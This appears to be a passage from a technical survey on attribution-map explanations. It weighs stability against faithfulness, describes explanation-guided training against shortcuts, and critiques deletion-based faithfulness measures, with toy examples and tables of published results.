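Tan and Tian argued that, contrary to common expectation, an explanation can become less faithful as it becomes more stable. They say this trade-off can arise for any model, and they proved that it exists for SmoothGrad. Yet Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing can improve stability and faithfulness together. As they widened the neighbourhood over which they smoothed, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity first fell and then rose.

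The two toy functions show how both results can be true. The function with the tiny wave, $g(x) = 3x + 0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$, has a gradient of 13 at some points. At such a point, the gradient predicts that raising $x$ by 0.1 will raise the output by 1.3, but the true increase is about 0.3. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.001$ averages the wave away and gives a score of 3, which predicts an increase of 0.3. The smoothed map is steadier and more accurate for a change of that size, but less accurate for a change of 0.00001, where the wave causes most of the change in output.

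Smoothing therefore helps while it removes wiggles much smaller than the changes the user cares about, and hurts once it starts to flatten real bends such as the one in $|x|$. If faithfulness means matching the exact rate of change at one point, any smoothing that changes the map makes it less faithful. People who agree on the mathematics can therefore disagree about whether there is a trade-off. Sarpong and Commey list the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions that every study of attribution maps should report.

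Experiments with real networks fit this account. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) notes that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. Methods such as Grad-CAM in effect explain a smoother stand-in for the network, and the paper defines and measures the resulting "explanation gap". A noisy map may be correct if the network relies on a single pixel.

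*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested MeTFA, a statistical method for smoothing maps, with two kinds of faithfulness measure. For some explanation methods, the smoothed maps scored slightly lower than the originals on the usual measures but much higher on measures designed to be robust to noise. The noise-robust measures suit a user who wants to know which features matter throughout a neighbourhood, but they also favour smoothed maps almost by design.

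Part of SmoothGrad's instability comes from sampling and can be removed without distorting the map. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) compared each test input with 10 close neighbours, using SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a method related to LIME. As the number of noisy copies increased, the average largest difference between the maps approached zero on all three datasets. SmoothGrad levelled off after about 200 copies. With few copies, two runs on the same input give different maps, and extra copies correct that error. Increasing $\sigma$, by contrast, changes the function that the map describes.

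Across explanation methods, stability only weakly predicts faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each method into a predictor and measures how well it reproduces the original model's outputs on new data. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with an established measure of faithfulness, but only $-0.24$ with max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

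### The case that stability leads to faithfulness

By contrast, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a robust interpretation should help uncover a causally faithful one. Without robustness, several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour, and a researcher has no good reason to prefer any of them.

The main example is a translation model that turns "the doctor" into the Spanish masculine "el doctor". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine output. It might respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's gender, which would not. Both readings fit the training data, so the researcher has to test sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors, and keep the reading that still holds.

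This kind of robustness requires an explanation's claim to remain true under new conditions, which is more demanding than requiring a heatmap to change little when someone adds noise. A constant heatmap fails this test when someone uses it to make a prediction. Lee and colleagues also call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation must predict what happens under changed conditions before anyone can act on it. Their argument therefore supports making robust claims about a network much more than it supports smoothing a heatmap.

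Two experiments give more direct evidence that the properties can improve together. In one, Yeh and colleagues found that every explanation method they tested had lower infidelity and lower max-sensitivity on an adversarially trained MNIST network than on an ordinary one. But both measures depend on the size of the network's outputs. Halving all the logits leaves every decision unchanged but halves the max-sensitivity of a gradient map and divides its infidelity by four. Adversarial training tends to shrink gradients, so some of the improvement may be only a change of scale.

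The other experiment avoids that problem by using predicted probabilities. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*, trained BERT, a widely used language model, to classify reviews from six datasets. The robustness part of their method, REGEX, penalizes large gradients, as Ross and Doshi-Velez did, and how much the prediction shifts under the small change to the word vectors that alters it most. The guidance part, which doesn't need people to mark any words, computes Integrated Gradients scores, hides the lowest-scoring words, and trains the network's attention weights to match the scores.

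Faithfulness was measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is how much of the predicted probability remains when only the highest-ranked words are kept. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability falls when those words are deleted. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table shows results on SST, a set of film reviews, for DeepLIFT and for scaled attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients.

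| Training | Sufficiency, DeepLIFT | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Comprehensiveness, DeepLIFT | Comprehensiveness, scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Guidance only | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Robustness only | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| REGEX (both) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The robustness part accounted for most of the improvement, and guidance without it did no better overall than ordinary training. The explanations also became more consistent. When Li and colleagues trained the same network from four random starting points, the top quarter of words overlapped by 0.41 to 0.56 with REGEX and by 0.33 to 0.44 without it. They suggest that robust training may bring the gradient closer to perpendicular to the nearest decision boundary, the effect that Wang, Fredrikson and Datta described for images.

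Li and colleagues also scored random maps, which can't be faithful, and this control shows that some of the gains in score don't reflect greater faithfulness. The table gives sufficiency scores, with ordinary training first and REGEX second. AmazInstr is a set of Amazon reviews.

| Map | SST | AmazInstr |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.38 → 0.30 | 0.16 → 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.17 → 0.58 |
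| DeepLIFT | 0.42 → 0.71 | 0.21 → 0.82 |

On AmazInstr, the sufficiency score of a random map more than tripled after REGEX training because the network had become better at classifying a review from a few arbitrary words. That ability raises the score of any map. It accounts for nearly all of Integrated Gradients' large gain, since the method's lead over random grew only from 0.01 to 0.06. DeepLIFT's lead grew from 0.05 to 0.30, so its maps did improve.

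Comprehensiveness sometimes fell. For Integrated Gradients on AmazInstr, it dropped from 0.29 to 0.19, and the lead over a random map stayed at 0.03. REGEX provides good evidence for some attribution methods on some datasets. That evidence concerns text, where deleting a word is a more natural change than blanking out a pixel.

### Explanations as unstable as the prediction

All the measures of stability so far treat less change as better. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) proposed instead that an explanation should be about as stable as the prediction it explains, which they call robustness equivalence. A faithful explanation should change if noise changes the prediction and stay the same if it doesn't.

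Researchers tested models that read a question and produce both an answer and a written explanation. They added random noise to the input and gradually increased its variance. They tracked the accuracy of the answers, how many answers changed, and how much the explanations helped another model predict the right answer. On CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, the answers and explanations both stayed stable up to a variance of 15 and had broken down by 20. The stability of answers and explanations was also linked on the other datasets.

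A constant explanation fails this test because it stays the same when the prediction flips. This is an advantage over max-sensitivity and the output-side score of Bhusal and colleagues, on which a constant explanation scores perfectly. The output-similarity measure of Kiourti and colleagues also doesn't penalize constant explanations, because it compares explanations only between inputs with nearly equal logits.

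Passing the robustness equivalence test doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Suppose one model answers the question and an unrelated model writes the explanation, both from the same noisy text. Enough noise will ruin both the answer and the explanation, perhaps at about the same level, even though they have no connection. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) therefore describes robustness equivalence as a necessary condition for a faithful written explanation.

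For attribution maps, passing the test isn't even necessary for faithfulness. Two of the earlier toy functions fail it although their gradient maps are exactly right. The sign of $3a - b$ is easy to flip, but its map never changes. The map of $\max(a, b)$ can reverse while the output stays the same.

The test fits maps of total contributions better. The gradient-times-input scores for $3a - b$ sum to the output, so at least one of them has to change whenever the output does. But the scores can also change while the output stays the same. For example, raising $a$ by 1 and $b$ by 3 raises $a$'s score by 3 and lowers $b$'s by 3. A faithful map of contributions has to show both changes.

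## Whether showing the right evidence means using it

A network that relies on a shortcut can still have a faithful attribution map. If a chest X-ray classifier identifies the hospital from a metal token, a faithful map highlights the token. Explanation-guided training tries to correct such a network through its map. People mark the evidence that should matter, and training penalizes the network when its map highlights anything else. The network might then stop relying on the token, or it might keep relying on the token while its map highlights the lungs.

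### The explanation-guided loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added an explanation term to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = \sum_{(x,\,y)} \Big[ -\log p_y(x) + \lambda_1 \sum_{j} A_j(x) \Big( \frac{\partial}{\partial x_j} \sum_{c} \log p_c(x) \Big)^2 \Big] + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2$$

The outer sum runs over training examples $x$ with correct class $y$, $j$ runs over input features, and $c$ runs over classes. The network gives class $c$ the probability $p_c(x)$, so the first term, for "right answers", is the usual classification loss. $A_j(x)$ is 1 if a person has marked feature $j$ of $x$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The middle term, for "right reasons", therefore penalizes the squared gradient only at irrelevant features. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the three terms.

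The loss contains log probabilities, so a network can't lower it by adding the same function to every logit. With two classes, let $z$ be the difference between the logits and $p$ the probability of the first class. The penalized gradient is then $(1 - 2p)\nabla z$, and a shared function cancels out of $z$. The penalty also vanishes for any input where $p = 1/2$, because the factor $1 - 2p$ is zero there.

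Ross and colleagues based the method on the idea that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, making them match expert knowledge should make the behaviour match it too. They tested this on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network scored 99.6 percent in training and 55 percent in testing. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96 percent, the level reached on ordinary MNIST.

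In another test, a network could classify every image correctly by checking either whether the four corner pixels matched or whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Networks consistently learned the corner rule, but switched to the top-row rule when Ross and colleagues penalized gradients in the corners. So constraining a map can change what a network relies on. But the networks were small, and the researchers knew exactly where the shortcut was.

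### Planted shortcuts in pictures of clothing

Dembinsky and colleagues planted other kinds of shortcut besides the coloured corner square. One version matched the subject of the background photograph to the type of clothing, and another tinted the whole picture a colour matched to the type. Each shortcut agreed with the label in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the 20,000 training images. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

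They compared four training objectives from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), an earlier method for answering questions about images. The rationale was the outline of the clothing.

| Objective | What it adds to training | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classify the clothing alone, on a plain background | The data |
| Uncertainty | Give all classes equal probability when the clothing is hidden | The data |
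| Invariance | Penalize map scores outside the clothing | The map |
| Alignment | Increase the cosine between the map and the outline | The map |

They then scored each network on shortcut robustness and on three other measures:

- Reliance is accuracy on the clothing alone minus accuracy on the shortcut alone.
- Plausibility is the share of the map's total score that falls on the clothing.
- Faithfulness is how well the map predicts which pixels the network needs to keep its prediction.

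The sufficiency objective improved shortcut robustness by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The invariance and alignment objectives raised the share of the explanation map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The networks with the most plausible maps were therefore usually not the most robust. The uncertainty objective rarely helped, and the objectives' separate gains did not add up when a network was trained with all four at once.

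Even the 4.8 points may be an overestimate, because the researchers chose the penalty strength for each objective that gave the best accuracy on images with random shortcuts. A developer who doesn't know about the shortcut wouldn't have such images. Accuracy often fell on images that still contained the shortcut, but this is expected, because relying on the shortcut helps a network classify those images correctly.

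### The coloured square, step by step

The ResNet-18 trained with all four objectives on images whose corner square matched the label 95 percent of the time became more accurate when the squares were random. It also became better at classifying the clothing alone and worse at classifying from the square alone, and its maps moved onto the clothing. Yet measured faithfulness fell for attribution methods of every type.

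The faithfulness measure, called the decaying degradation score, removes pixels in two orders:

$$\mathrm{DDS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \,\big(U_t - D_t\big), \qquad w_t = \Big(1 - \frac{t-1}{T}\Big)^3$$

Pixels are removed in $T$ steps. $D_t$ is 1 if the network still predicts the same class after $t$ steps of removal from the highest score down, and 0 if not. $U_t$ is defined the same way for removal from the lowest score up. With a good map, the prediction should change early in the first order and late in the second. The factor $w_t$ gives the early steps most of the weight.

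Dembinsky and colleagues think training increased the clothing's prominence in the map more than it increased the network's reliance on the clothing. The ordinary network relied on the square, and its map correctly highlighted the square. The guided network relied more on the clothing but still responded to the square more than its map showed.

A toy calculation shows how this lowers the score and suggests another cause. Suppose a picture has four parts: the clothing, the square and two pieces of background. The ordinary network keeps its prediction as long as the square is there. The guided network keeps its prediction as long as either the clothing or the square is there, since both usually indicate the same class.

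| Network relies on | Order of parts in the map | DDS |
|---|---|---|
| The square | Square, clothing, background | 1.55 |
| Either one | Clothing, square, background | 0.55 |
| Either one | Clothing, background, square | 0 |

The bottom row fits the researchers' explanation, because the map wrongly ranks the square last. But the score is already a point lower in the middle row, where the map is correct. Removing the clothing first leaves the square, which is enough to keep the prediction.

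Another of their results supports the same conclusion. When the background matched the label 95 percent of the time, sufficiency improved both accuracy and reliance but lowered the faithfulness score for all six attribution methods. Sufficiency does not constrain the map, so it is less likely that the score fell because the map changed more than the behaviour did. Part of the fall may come from how such scores respond to a network with more than one source of evidence.

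### How a map can improve on its own

Maps can expose shortcuts well when the network has not been trained on the maps. In 2024, *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, compared two digit classifiers on images with a coloured square. The highest-scoring pixel lay in the square in 93.7 percent of images for a network that had learned to rely on the colour, and in none for a network trained with random colours.

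Dembinsky and colleagues use Goodhart's law to explain the difference that training makes. Under this law, a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it. Training adjusts millions of weights to lower the penalty, and changing the evidence the network relies on is only one way to lower it.

For example, let $a$ and $b$ be neighbouring clothing pixels that are always nearly equal, and let $s$ be the square. A network with the output $a + s$ has the gradient map $(1, 0, 1)$, so half of the score falls on the clothing. Training can add $10(a - b)$ to the output, which is close to zero for every real image. The map becomes $(11, -10, 1)$, with 95 percent of the absolute score on the clothing. With signs ignored, the map's cosine with the outline rises from 0.5 to 0.997. The decisions stay almost the same, and the square matters exactly as much as before. The bank in Anders and colleagues'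 example hid its reliance on gender in the same way.

If all three pixels have the value 1, Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zeros gives the same scores, so its map improves too. But hiding both clothing pixels at once changes the output by 1, as does hiding the square, so a method that hides whole regions would still give the clothing and the square equal importance. This is consistent with Dembinsky and colleagues' finding that guidance improved the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps more than the maps from LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which hides one patch at a time. It doesn't prove that their networks learned this particular trick.

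The loss of Ross and colleagues blocks the trick, because it penalizes the absolute size of the gradient on the square instead of its share of the total. It leaves another way out. Suppose the square takes only the values $-1$ and $1$ in training, and the network computes

$$h(s) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s + \tfrac{1}{2}) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - \tfrac{1}{2}) - 1$$

This gives $-1$ at $s = -1$ and $1$ at $s = 1$ but is flat around both values, so the penalty is zero even though the output depends entirely on the square. Training on images without the square closes both loopholes, because a network that relies on the square gets those images wrong.

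### Hiding evidence in the lower layers

Language models can also show the right evidence without using it. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a transformer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that pushed the attention weights of its top layer towards words in a rationale. They then checked the result with attribution methods that the penalty did not involve. In the table, a higher score means that an attribution map ranks the rationale words higher, and a random ranking would score about 50.

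| Map | Ordinary training | Penalty on top-layer attention | Strict limit on attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient times input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

The penalty more than doubled the score of the map it acted on but barely changed the scores of most others. Each layer of a transformer mixes information between words, so lower layers can copy information from any word onto the rationale words before the top layer computes its attention weights. The top-layer map then highlights the right words, even though the information came from other words.

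A penalty on attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers, is harder to satisfy this way. An ordinary penalty hardly changed the rollout map. When Ferreira and colleagues instead required the explanation loss to stay close to its lowest achievable value, every map moved towards the rationales, so the network probably did rely more on those words. But it got worse at the task, with its F1 score falling by 1.4 to 2.5 points on four sets of reviews from other sources.

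The weaker penalty on top-layer attention, which barely changed the other attention maps, slightly raised the average F1 score on all four sets. The gain therefore probably did not come from greater reliance on the rationale words. Much of it came from having fewer bad training runs. Nobody had planted a shortcut in these reviews, and words outside the rationale may carry real evidence about the reviewer's opinion, which a network loses if it ignores them.

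### When the shortcut overlaps the evidence

Sufficiency worked best against corner squares and strongly matched backgrounds, because keeping only the clothing removes both. It worked less well against a colour tint, which covers the clothing too.

Medical images often have shortcuts of this second kind. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues built two X-ray tasks in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90 percent of the sick patients in the training data came from one of two sources. In the second, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90 percent of the sick patients in the training data had been X-rayed from the same direction. The test images reversed both patterns. The rationale for the enlarged heart was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, and the rationales for pneumonia were boxes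 that experts had drawn around it.

The researchers compared several ways to use these rationales. One method trained the network on images whose pixels outside the rationale were shuffled. ActDiff penalized differences between the network's internal activity on an image and on its shuffled copy. GradMask and the loss of Ross and colleagues penalized gradients outside the rationale. In the table, accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Overlap is the area shared by the rationale and the map's top pixels, divided by the total area they cover.

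| Training | Heart, accuracy | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, accuracy | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled outside the rationale | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff raised accuracy from far below chance to 0.68, but overlap fell slightly. GradMask gave the best overlap and was the only method that clearly improved both measures, though it raised accuracy only to chance. On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask both improved accuracy and overlap. Shuffling gave the highest average accuracy there, but its results varied a lot between runs and its map was slightly worse than with ordinary training.

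Viviano and colleagues suggest that misleading cues may lie inside the region that the expert marked as the rationale. The direction of an X-ray changes how the lungs themselves look, so a network can recognize the direction from that region. They also made a synthetic test in which the network counted crosses and the shortcut was a box placed away from the crosses. In that test, accuracy and overlap did rise together.

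A network can also rely on a shortcut that is a property of the right object. Bang and colleagues give the example of a network that recognizes apples by their redness because every apple in its training data is red. Its map would highlight exactly the apple, but the network would still fail to recognize a green one. Across 195 ImageNet classifiers, they found no correlation between how well the maps matched the labelled objects and how well the networks transferred to CIFAR-100 with one example per class. They caution that a network may not need to find the right object in CIFAR-100's small, simple pictures.

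Guidance can also lower performance when there is no shortcut to remove. When Viviano and colleagues made the source of the X-ray uninformative, ordinary training scored 0.93 on the heart task, while ActDiff scored 0.63.

### Where the rationale comes from

Drawing rationales by hand is expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In 2026, Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, proposed ALIGN, which trains a second network, the masker, to produce them. The masker outputs a mask $M(x)$ with values between 0 and 1, and training pushes the following difference towards 1:

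$$f_y\big(x \odot M(x)\big) - f_y\big(x \odot (1 - M(x))\big)$$

Here $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The classifier should be confident when given only the masked region and unsure when given only the rest. Further penalties keep the mask small and smooth. Training alternates between the two networks, and the classifier learns to match its Grad-CAM heatmap to the current mask.

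Hong and colleagues trained models on each of four photograph collections and tested them on each of the other three, giving 12 combinations. ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in eight combinations and worse than ordinary training in the other four. Its accuracy averaged 65.9 percent across all 12, compared with 64.6 percent for ordinary training. DRE, an earlier method, is a useful control because its reported scores on familiar data are identical to those of ALIGN without the guidance term. It averaged 64.2 percent on the new collections, so guidance seems to have added between one and two points. The effect varied widely. ALIGN scored 15 points higher than DRE when trained on LabelMe and tested on VOC2007, but 17 points lower when trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101.

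The quality of the masks affected accuracy. Hong and colleagues replaced the learned masks with the output of SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model that outlines objects without being given the task. SAM sometimes outlined the surroundings instead of the object. On familiar data, its masks lowered accuracy on all four collections compared with no guidance, by up to 2.7 points. Greyscale copies of the image, which Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training uses as its targets, lowered accuracy on three of the four.

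Unlike a human rationale, a learned mask can reflect the classifier's own mistakes, because the masker finds the region that makes the classifier confident. If the classifier relies on grass to recognize cows, that region includes grass, and the guidance term then rewards the classifier for highlighting it. The preference for small, smooth masks may favour compact objects, but nothing in the loss distinguishes a cow from something that regularly appears with cows.

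Hong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for good masks. They show that a network's errors change less between domains if its output hardly responds to the background. They assume that a well-guided network has this property, which is the point in dispute. The function $h(s)$ has zero gradient at every training value and still depends entirely on the shortcut.

### When guiding the map does change decisions

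Guiding the map improved accuracy much more in the original VisFIS experiments than in the clothing study. Ying and colleagues tested networks on questions whose mix of types differed from the training data. The table shows results for computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, for which software supplied exact rationales. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the network's map and the rationale, multiplied by 100.

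| Training | Accuracy on the new mix (%) | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 28.8 |
| Alignment only | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| Sufficiency only | 40.9 | 16.3 |
| Sufficiency with random parts kept | 39.1 | 17.3 |
| All four objectives | 43.8 | 22.7 |

Alignment alone added 4.8 points, slightly more than sufficiency. These networks received a list of detected objects instead of raw pixels, and the shift was in the questions, so the result may not carry over to shortcuts in photographs. Using all four objectives together gave the best accuracy but a less plausible map than ordinary training. Keeping random parts of the scene produced more than half of sufficiency's gain, so much of that gain came from practice with incomplete images. The full method did need real rationales, though, and its accuracy fell to 33.3 percent with random ones.

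Ying and colleagues also examined about 4 million predictions. When an explanation scored well on faithfulness, predictions with the most plausible maps were right about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 12.5 percent for those with the least plausible maps. Plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy when the explanation scored badly on faithfulness. This is a correlation, but it fits the condition that Ross and colleagues set out, since a map can only guide a network if it reflects what the network does.

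The clearest evidence that guidance through the map can redirect a network comes from photographs of birds. In 2023, Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used training images in which waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds always on land. They rewarded the network for the share of positive attribution inside a box:

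$$L_{\text{guide}} = -\,\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{box}} \max(\phi_i, 0)}{\sum_{i} \max(\phi_i, 0)}$$

The network was a B-cos ResNet-50, a design whose built-in maps give each pixel's exact contribution to the output. These maps reflect the computation more closely than gradients do, though contributions inside the box can still cancel each other. Only 1 percent of the training images had boxes.

The researchers trained the network to identify the bird in one version of the experiment, rewarding attribution inside the box, and the background in the other, rewarding attribution outside it. Bird and background always matched in training, so the labels carried the same information in both versions and only the guidance differed. They then tested the network on waterbirds on land, where the two cues conflict.

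| Guidance | Classified by the bird | Classified by the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 56.6% |
| Towards the bird | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| Towards the background | 37.2% | 62.8% |

The decisions moved in whichever direction the guidance pointed, which a general smoothing effect could not explain. On ordinary photographs without a planted shortcut, Rao and colleagues mostly found a trade-off between accuracy and well-placed maps, as expected if the surroundings provide useful evidence there. Guidance towards the bird left much of the shortcut in place, and the network still misclassified 44 percent of the waterbirds on land.

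## Whether faithfulness can be measured well enough to decide

In the bird experiment, the researchers knew which cues the network could use because they had arranged the photographs. For most networks nobody knows this, so any claim that robust training makes maps more or less faithful depends on a test that doesn't require knowing the cues. Infidelity is one such test, and most of the others remove features from the input and record how the output changes.

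### Deleting features and keeping them

A deletion test, such as the one Nourelahi and colleagues used, replaces an input's features one by one with a neutral value, starting with the feature the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the model's output should fall early.

For text, the two standard scores are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Li and colleagues used to test REGEX. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted class's probability drops when the top-ranked words are removed. Sufficiency is normally how much it drops when only those words are kept, so lower is better. Li and colleagues instead reported the probability that remained. Many studies average each score over several choices of how many top-ranked words to remove or keep.

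Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, give a small example with two linear functions of four features:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

At the input $(1,1,1,1)$, both outputs are 1 and each feature's contribution equals its weight. The table shows the total drop in output as we set features to 0, starting with the feature that contributes most.

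| Features deleted | Drop in $f_1$ | Drop in $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Deleting features from the smallest contribution up, which gives the averaged form of sufficiency, produces average drops of 0.50 for the first function and 0.35 for the second. Both maps are perfect, and the second function does better on both scores only because $f_2$ depends mostly on one feature.

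Comprehensiveness also depends on how a function combines its features. Suppose one function adds 0.7 to its output if either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present and 0.3 if either $x_3$ or $x_4$ is, while a second function adds the same amounts only if both features in a pair are present. The best possible deletion order gives the first function a comprehensiveness of 0.6, and the worst possible order gives the second 0.65, so a useless map of the second function scores higher than the best map of the first.

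### Comparing maps from different networks

Real networks differ in the same way. On short restaurant and business reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. They propose rescaling each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion can reach:

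$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

With this correction, the maps of $f_1$ and $f_2$ both score a perfect 1 on comprehensiveness. Trying every order is impossible for long texts, so a search keeps only the most promising orders at each step. For a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), the search took about 10 minutes on one graphics processor.

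Normalization changed the rankings of models much more than the rankings of attribution methods. Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on 12 language models and measured the correlation between rankings before and after normalization, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. On five sets of longer texts, the correlation was between 0.81 and 0.99 for rankings of attribution methods on the same model. For rankings of models, it was as low as 0.25 for comprehensiveness and 0.43 for sufficiency.

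Deletion scores are therefore much safer for choosing a method for one network than for deciding which of two networks has the more faithful maps. The question about robustness requires comparing networks. Edin and colleagues list 11 studies that compared uncorrected scores across models, including the one that introduced REGEX. They didn't rerun those studies or test robustly trained networks, so REGEX's gains are uncertain but haven't been refuted.

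### Damage caused by the deletion

An older objection applies even within a single network. Deleting part of an input could change the output because it removes evidence or because it creates an input unlike anything in the training data.

The bank from Anders and colleagues' example shows how badly this can go. Its altered classifier computes

$$0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income} + 1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$$

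For a man with an income of 1 and taxes of 0.4, the score is 1, and gender supplies 0.9 of it. Deleting gender lowers the score by 0.9. Deleting income lowers it by 400.1, because the input now describes someone who pays tax on no income. A deletion test would therefore favour the map that hides the bank's reliance on gender. Deleting income and taxes together correctly lowers the score by only 0.1.

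The choice of output can also mislead. Srinivas and Fleuret apply their reading of logits as a model of the data to the deletion test. If $x'$ is the image after deletion, then

$$f_i(x') - f_i(x) = \log \frac{p(x' \mid i)}{p(x \mid i)}$$

A deletion test on logits thus measures how much less typical of class $i$ the image becomes when altered, according to the network's implicit model. This can be unrelated to how the network distinguishes between classes. In the earlier example with logits $2a + 10b$ and $10b$, let $a = b = 1$. Deleting $b$ lowers the first logit by 10 but leaves the probability of the first class at 0.88. Deleting $a$ lowers that logit by only 2, but the probability falls to 0.5.

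The implicit model can also be poor. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100, it gave noisy copies of photographs a higher density than the photographs themselves. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead of the change in logits. This removes the effect of anything the logits have in common, but it doesn't help in the bank example, where decisions do change when a feature is missing.

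### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (Remove and Retrain), the test that Kim and colleagues used on robust networks, to deal with the damage that removing pixels does to an image. ROAR removes the pixels a map ranks highest from both the training and test images, then retrains the network, so the test images resemble those it was trained on. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random pixels, the map has identified useful information.

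The drawback is that the test examines a different network, which may succeed using evidence the original did not use, as in the toy data of Tsipras and colleagues. The new network can also learn from the shape of the removed region. If a map marks every pixel of a handwritten 3, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of a 3, and the new network can learn to recognize the digit from that hole. Accuracy then stays high, so the test gives a good map a bad score.

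A successor, ROAD (Remove and Debias), addresses the second problem. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the shape of the removed region harder to detect. It then tests the original network without retraining. This saves nearly all the computation and ensures that the test uses the network being explained. However, that network never trained on filled-in images, so there is again some risk that the filling itself disrupts its predictions.

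### Criteria that disagree about the same map

Accepted criteria can disagree even on a single undamaged network. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a function of four features that returns 20 when all are present. Deleting one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. But because the features interact strongly, the two with the largest drops produce an output of only 1 when the other two are absent.

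The table compares three maps of this function. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two highest-ranked features of each map, and infidelity deletes one feature at a time.

| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| $(2, 4, 3, 1)$ | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| $(2, 1, 4, 3)$ | 28 | 14 | 19 |

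A different map scores best on each criterion. The first map exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, but its top two features are the worst pair to keep and the least damaging pair to remove.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these scores measure different things, so none is a faulty measurement of what another measures. A reader may take an attribution map as a prediction of the effect of changing each feature, as a list of features the output depends on, or as a list of features that are enough by themselves to produce the output. A criterion has to specify which changed inputs to examine, which responses count in the map's favour and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing criteria in these terms. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme because it changes the network.

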